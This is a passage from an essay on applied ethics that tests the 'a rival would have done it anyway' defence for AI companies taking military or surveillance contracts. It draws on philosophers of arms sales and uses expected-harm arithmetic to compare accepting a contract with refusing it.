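The philosopher William MacAskill (2013) uses replaceability to give career advice in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He imagines a graduate named Sophie who could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, someone nearly as good would take it and save nine. Taking the job would therefore save only one extra life a week. She might do far more good by taking a well-paid job and giving most of her salary away, because whoever would otherwise have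 had that job would probably have kept the money.

MacAskill extends this argument to some jobs that many people think are wrong. If Sophie doesn't become an engineer at a petrochemical company, someone else will, and the company will probably emit just as much carbon dioxide. So she harms nobody by taking the job, as long as she doesn't increase emissions, and her donations do a lot of good. He doesn't extend the argument to hit men, concentration camp guards or child traffickers. One practical reason he gives is that a person decent enough to want to give the money away could hardly bring themselves to do such work.

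An AI company could argue similarly that a military contract pays for its safety research. But Sophie's defence depends on her doing no more harm than her replacement would. Suppose a secret police force can buy a model from either a careful company or a careless one, and the careful company's model is much better at finding dissidents. It will find people whom the careless company's model would have missed. Those people are worse off because the careful company took the contract, and its safety research does not compensate them.

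The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, an early promoter of the argument, retreated from it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It apologised for having sometimes presented replaceability too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It pointed out that the argument shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, and half of a great deal of harm is still a great deal. Employers often can't find anyone else suitable at the same salary, and when they can, the second choice may be much worse at the job. The best candidate for a harmful job may therefore do the most harm. The organisation added that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway.

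All this applies to companies too. A customer usually chooses a supplier because it offers something the others don't, so a company can't easily argue to critics that any other model would have done just as well if it also tells investors that its own is the best in the world.

### Dealing in order to prevent worse dealing

Gardner thinks the arms dealer's excuse fails because of the dealer's reasons for selling. A dealer who makes a sale adds one of his own and prevents one by a competitor. The two don't cancel out, because he is responsible for his own sales in a way that he isn't for his competitors'. He can use the competitor's sale to justify his own only if he sold in order to prevent it, which hardly any arms dealer can honestly claim.

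Gardner thinks such a justification is possible. If kidnappers will torture a hundred people unless their captive tortures one, he thinks the captive should do it. The captive would be acting to prevent the other torture, and would prevent far more than he committed. A dealer who really did sell a few rifles to stop a rival from selling nerve gas might have a similar defence.

If a greedy company's model would cause fewer deaths than its rival's, people in the line of fire should hope that the greedy company gets the contract. But the company's motives still matter to them, because they affect what it does later. If care becomes expensive, a company that wants to keep a careless rival out will go on being careful, while one that only wants the money may stop, and its model may then be no safer than the rival's.

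OpenAI published two reasons for working with the Pentagon. Neither was about keeping out a less careful supplier, so those reasons alone could not meet Gardner's condition. Another AI company might say that it competes for military work to displace careless rivals, and it could have that reason while also wanting the money. But if it would have signed even if its rivals had been careful, their carelessness was not its reason for signing.

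James Christensen, a political philosopher at the University of Essex, makes a similar distinction in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. He calls a seller *conditional* if it sells to an oppressive government only when it expects the sale to make no difference, and *unconditional* if it would sell regardless. Outsiders can rarely tell which kind a seller is. A seller might point to customers it has turned away, but it may have refused them to protect its reputation or to avoid offending an ally, and the people who made those decisions may since have left.

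Some evidence could still help show whether a company took a military contract to keep careless firms out. A company with that motive should be content to lose the contract to a more careful firm, so fighting just as hard against a rival with stricter safeguards would cast doubt on that motive. Before signing, the company could also record which competitor it expects would take the contract otherwise and what that competitor would do worse, then let an outside auditor compare the record with what happened. Christensen suggests that a seller could share its profits with the victims. After selling tear gas to the Hong Kong police, for example, Britain could have given much of the proceeds to the city's democracy movement. If an AI company gave away everything it earned from a contract, its claim that it hadn't signed for the money would be much easier to believe.

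### The arithmetic of substitution

Even a sincere company can be mistaken about what would happen if it refused. Suppose a customer will do 80 units of harm if a careful company supplies it, 100 if a substitute does, and 20 if nobody does, because it can do some harm without AI. Let *p* be the probability that a substitute takes the work. If the careful company refuses, the expected harm is

100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 80*p*

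| Chance of a substitute | Expected harm if the careful company refuses | Harm if it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 80 |
| 50% | 60 | 80 |
| 75% | 80 | 80 |
| 90% | 92 | 80 |
| 100% | 100 | 80 |

So refusing does less harm if *p* is below 0.75, even when a careless rival is more likely than not to take the contract. The careful company prevents 60 units of harm if it refuses and nobody else takes the contract, but only 20 if it accepts work that a careless rival would otherwise have done.

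If the substitute would be exactly as careful, the expected harm after a refusal is 20 + 60*p*, which is below 80 unless *p* is exactly 1. Refusal therefore makes no difference only if the customer is certain to find a substitute, and any chance that the customer will go without is a reason to refuse.

In general, the break-even probability is the extra harm from the careful company's supply, compared with no supply, divided by the extra harm from the substitute's supply. Here that is 60/80, or 0.75. If the careful company were only slightly better than its rival, with a harm of 95, the break-even probability would rise to 75/80, or about 0.94. If the company were far better, with a harm of 40, the probability would fall to 20/80, or 0.25. The answer depends heavily on how much more careful the company really is, and companies are likely to overestimate that.

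The calculation also counts only harm. If a model helps soldiers tell fighters from civilians, the harm without it might be 90 rather than 20, and refusing would be worse however likely a substitute is. People who disagree about a contract may agree about *p* but disagree about how much harm would occur without the model.

#### Delay, quality and price

A substitute usually needs time to take over. Suppose the contract lasts two years and the substitute needs six months to start. If the customer goes without AI for those six months, it does harm at the lower rate for a quarter of the contract, and the total harm with a substitute is a quarter of 20 plus three quarters of 100, which is 80. The careful company then does no worse by refusing, even if a substitute is certain. But the delay reduces harm only if the customer goes without AI. The Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared to replace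 it, so the months it took to switch do not count as months without AI.

A much worse substitute strengthens the case for accepting. If the substitute would do 140 units of harm instead of 100, without any delay, refusing is better only if *p* is below 0.5. But the substitute has to be worse for the victims. Christensen points out in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* that when a country with better weapons than its competitors sells to an oppressive government, it makes that government better at oppression. Similarly, a careful AI company may have the most capable model, which would reduce harm if the customer wanted to avoid bombing the wrong building but increase it if the customer wanted to find dissidents.

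Christensen adds that each extra seller tends to lower the price, so the buyer can afford more weapons. Suppose a substitute facing less competition charges 25% more. A customer with a fixed budget then gets four fifths as much, and if the extra harm falls in proportion, the total with a substitute drops from 100 to 84. The break-even point rises to about 0.94. The higher price matters more to a small police force than to the Pentagon, which can easily pay a little more. Christensen also concedes that competition has the benefit of reducing what oppressive governments earn from selling arms themselves.

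If all three changes apply, the delay and the higher price reduce the harm from the worse substitute to 92, and the break-even point is about 0.83. That is close to the original 0.75, even though each change alone moved it a good deal. A company that mentions only the worse substitute can make the case for accepting look much stronger than it is.

#### The effect on other companies

So far we have treated *p* as fixed, but a refusal can change it. Suppose a substitute is 90% likely to step in if the careful company declines quietly, but only 70% likely if it explains its refusal publicly. Explaining the refusal publicly then lowers the expected harm from 92 to 76. Accepting would do less harm than refusing quietly, but more than refusing publicly. Christensen makes the related point that governments lose any chance of persuading others not to sell arms to a regime once they sell arms to it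 themselves. Acceptance can also spread, because each company that signs gives the next one an example to point to, as Google's rivals did in 2026.

A public refusal can also raise *p*, because rivals may become more afraid to refuse if the government punishes the company severely enough. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's example did more to encourage other companies or to frighten them.

80,000 Hours noted that someone who loses a job to a better candidate works somewhere else. Likewise, a careless AI company that loses a contract to a careful one will bid for another, with engineers who now have time to spare. The 20 units of harm that the careful company prevented in one city may then occur in another.

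#### What a company would have to know

Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but a company that relies on the argument should at least try. Christensen lists some of the questions an arms exporter would have to answer: how much the customer wants and when, whether other suppliers can deliver it in time, whether their governments might stop them, and what they would charge. An exporter that doesn't ask these questions can't defend the sale by finding out afterwards that another supplier was ready to make it. The harm may have been the same either way, but the exporter didn't know that when it took the risk.

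Some permissions are so broad that whoever grants them can't know whether refusing would have made a difference. In 2015 the British government gave a company an open licence to sell Hong Kong unlimited amounts of tear gas and other riot control equipment. Christensen argues that a government that doesn't know how much it has allowed can't claim to know that it made no difference. Similarly, an AI company that agrees to "any lawful use" on a network it can't see doesn't know what the customer will do with its model, so it can hardly know that the customer would have done the same with another.

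### Harm that no rival would have done

In a variation on Jim's case by the philosopher Victor Tadros, the soldier means to shoot only one villager, and if Jim shoots the villager instead, he gets some jelly beans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off, but Jim would surely be wrong to shoot. Christensen notes that, unlike Jim, most arms exporters don't need anyone to get hurt. They would make the same profit if rebels blew up the weapons on the day they arrived.

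In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen tries to answer the no-difference claim without relying on such intuitions. He argues that selling arms to an oppressive government can do a harm of its own, because the victims could reasonably take the sale to mean that the seller doesn't care what happens to them. He calls this an *expressed harm*, and it can occur even if the seller does care. He compares it to an employer who turns down a Black applicant because someone else was better qualified, but behaves in a way that leads the applicant to reasonably conclude that the reason was racism. The employer has insulted the applicant without intending to.

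When Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on democracy protesters in 2014, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, dismissed concerns about the gas's origin by saying that "they could buy CS gas from the US". American gas would have hurt the protesters' eyes just as much, but they would have had less reason to think that Britain held them in contempt.

The argument that refusal avoids an insult is more persuasive about offers than about sales. If one country refuses to sell a government tear gas, another might make the sale and express the same contempt. But ten countries can offer tear gas at once, or invite the same police chief to their arms fairs, and each offer adds an insult. If five AI companies publicly compete to supply a ministry that jails journalists, only one will get the contract, but the journalists' families can see that all five wanted it.

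Expressed harm is real but usually small. Most people would rather be insulted than imprisoned. In the example above, it might raise the harm of accepting from 80 to 81. That increase would refute the claim that selling makes no difference, but not the claim that a substitute would be much worse. Expressed harm is also smaller when victims never learn who supplied the government, which is common with classified systems. Christensen doesn't think this justifies secret sales, because secrecy makes corruption and other harms more likely.

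### Contributions too small to notice

Companies sometimes also defend themselves by saying that their share of a harm is too small to matter. Glover answered this with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. Each steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed nobody, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit does a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch.

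The philosopher Adam Elga gives a more rigorous argument in *Against the no-difference argument* (2023). He imagines a machine that causes discomfort to one victim. A thousand people can each turn it up by one level. The victim can't tell any level from the next, but level 0 is painless and level 1,000 is horrible. Each person reasons that one more level can't make the victim worse off, and that anything guaranteed not to make her worse off is permissible.

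Elga shows that these two assumptions can't both be true. Suppose a fair lottery picks a level from 0 to 999, and someone can choose to add one to the result. If one more level never makes the victim worse off, adding one is guaranteed not to hurt her, so it should be permissible. But adding one changes the range to 1 to 1,000. Levels 1 to 999 are as likely as before, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of no pain has become a one-in-a-thousand chance of horrible pain. That is plainly worse for her, and doing it for no reason is not permissible.

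Elga's argument is a problem for companies that each supply a small part of something harmful. Suppose a thousand firms sell a government data and software for tracking dissidents, and each product improves the tracking too little for anyone to notice. No firm can conclude from this that its own product does no harm. But the argument doesn't address the claim that if one firm refused, another would supply the same part and the tracking would be just as effective.

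### True for each company and false for all of them

Suppose three equally careful companies can supply a customer, and each will take the work if the others refuse. The customer does 80 units of harm if any of them supplies it and 20 if none does. Each company can truthfully say that refusing alone would not reduce the harm, but if all three refused, the harm would fall by 60 units.

If each of three companies says that it should take the work because its rivals are less careful, at least two are wrong, since at most one can be more careful than both of the others. They may all be sincere, because people who work hard on safety see their own precautions every day and know little about anyone else's.

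Glover rejects the reply that each company should do what would be best if everyone did it. A country that disarms because the world would be better if every country disarmed may be invaded. Similarly, a company that refuses alone does not produce the benefits of everyone refusing, and in this example its refusal changes nothing.

Refusals can build on each other, though. Glover describes *spirals*, in which each person who does something makes others more likely to do it, as when people see a small party gaining votes and decide it is worth voting for. The first few refusals may make later ones possible even if they seem to achieve nothing. But nobody can tell in advance how many refusals it takes to start a spiral, or whether one will start. One company that doesn't refuse can also keep the customer supplied, as Dow did after the other manufacturers had given up napalm B.

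### What joint refusal would need

Companies could refuse together, but enough of them would have to join to make a substitute unlikely, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a careful company has four possible substitutes, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. For that chance to fall below 75%, each of the four would have to be more than about 71% likely to refuse.

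Each company would also want to know that the others were keeping their word, which is difficult when contracts are secret, because a company could publicly refuse and then do the work on a classified network. The companies would also have to define the forbidden work clearly enough that none could do it under another name. Each company's promise could take effect only once all the others had promised too, so that none would lose business alone. But no promise can stop customers from using a model whose weights are already public, and Palantir's replacements for Claude included open-weight models. Joint refusal therefore works best for uses that need the most advanced models or the help of the company's own engineers.

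Antitrust law is another obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to supply a customer may count as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1990 it ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. AI companies could reply that, unlike the lawyers, they would be giving up money rather than asking for more. They would still be taking a considerable legal risk, and the government they refused to supply could sue them.

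Each company can still legally decide on its own to refuse certain work and publish its decision, even if its rivals decide the same, as long as they haven't agreed to do so. Companies can also generally lobby together for a law that would forbid the work. Such a law would bind every supplier in the country, including new ones, and could punish violators. It wouldn't bind suppliers abroad, but a government that had banned the work at home shouldn't buy it from them. A law would also leave the decision to legislators, whom voters can replace, rather than to a few companies.

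### What the argument can excuse

Sometimes the argument works. Suppose a prison service is about to buy a model that recommends which prisoners to release, and the likely supplier has never checked it for errors. A careful company thinks no prison should use such a model, but it can't stop the purchase. It bids for the contract, tests its own model thoroughly, and makes officials record their reasons whenever they refuse to release someone. The model's mistakes still keep some prisoners in prison, but fewer than the other supplier's model would have. If the company took the work for that reason, and had good evidence that the prison service would otherwise have bought the untested model, it was probably right to take it.

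The same company would lose this excuse if it did the work no better than its rival. Promising to be careful isn't enough if the contract takes away the means to do so. A provider that can't see the customer's prompts, change the model or object to lawful uses can be more careful than its rivals only in how it trains and tests the model beforehand. That care might still matter a great deal, particularly if the main danger is that the model makes mistakes, but it may matter very little if the main danger is that the customer will use a reliable model to do something wrong.

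The excuse also applies only to the decision it was made for. A company may have taken a contract when its only competitor was reckless, but by the time the contract is up for renewal, there may be three careful competitors, or none that still wants the work. The company has to work out the probabilities again each time, and drop the excuse if they no longer support it.

Some acts contribute so directly to a wrong that the argument that someone else would do them anyway can't justify them, except in desperate cases like Jim's. An engineer who enters the names of peaceful protesters for the police to arrest can't defend himself by saying that a colleague would have entered them. He is more a participant in the arrests than a supplier, and his colleague would also have been doing something terrible.

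Even when a company was right to accept the work, it still has a part in what the customer does, whether or not another supplier would have replaced it. Under Kutz's principle, making no difference is not a defence, and Gardner would still expect the company to justify its contribution. If the prison service's model keeps someone in prison by mistake, that person is entitled to an explanation and help from the company that supplied it, even if a competitor might have done worse.

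A company that says it would give up some kind of work if everyone else did should support a law that would make everyone give it up. If it lobbies against that law instead, it is helping to keep the work legal for its rivals, and it can't use their willingness to do the work as an excuse for doing it too.
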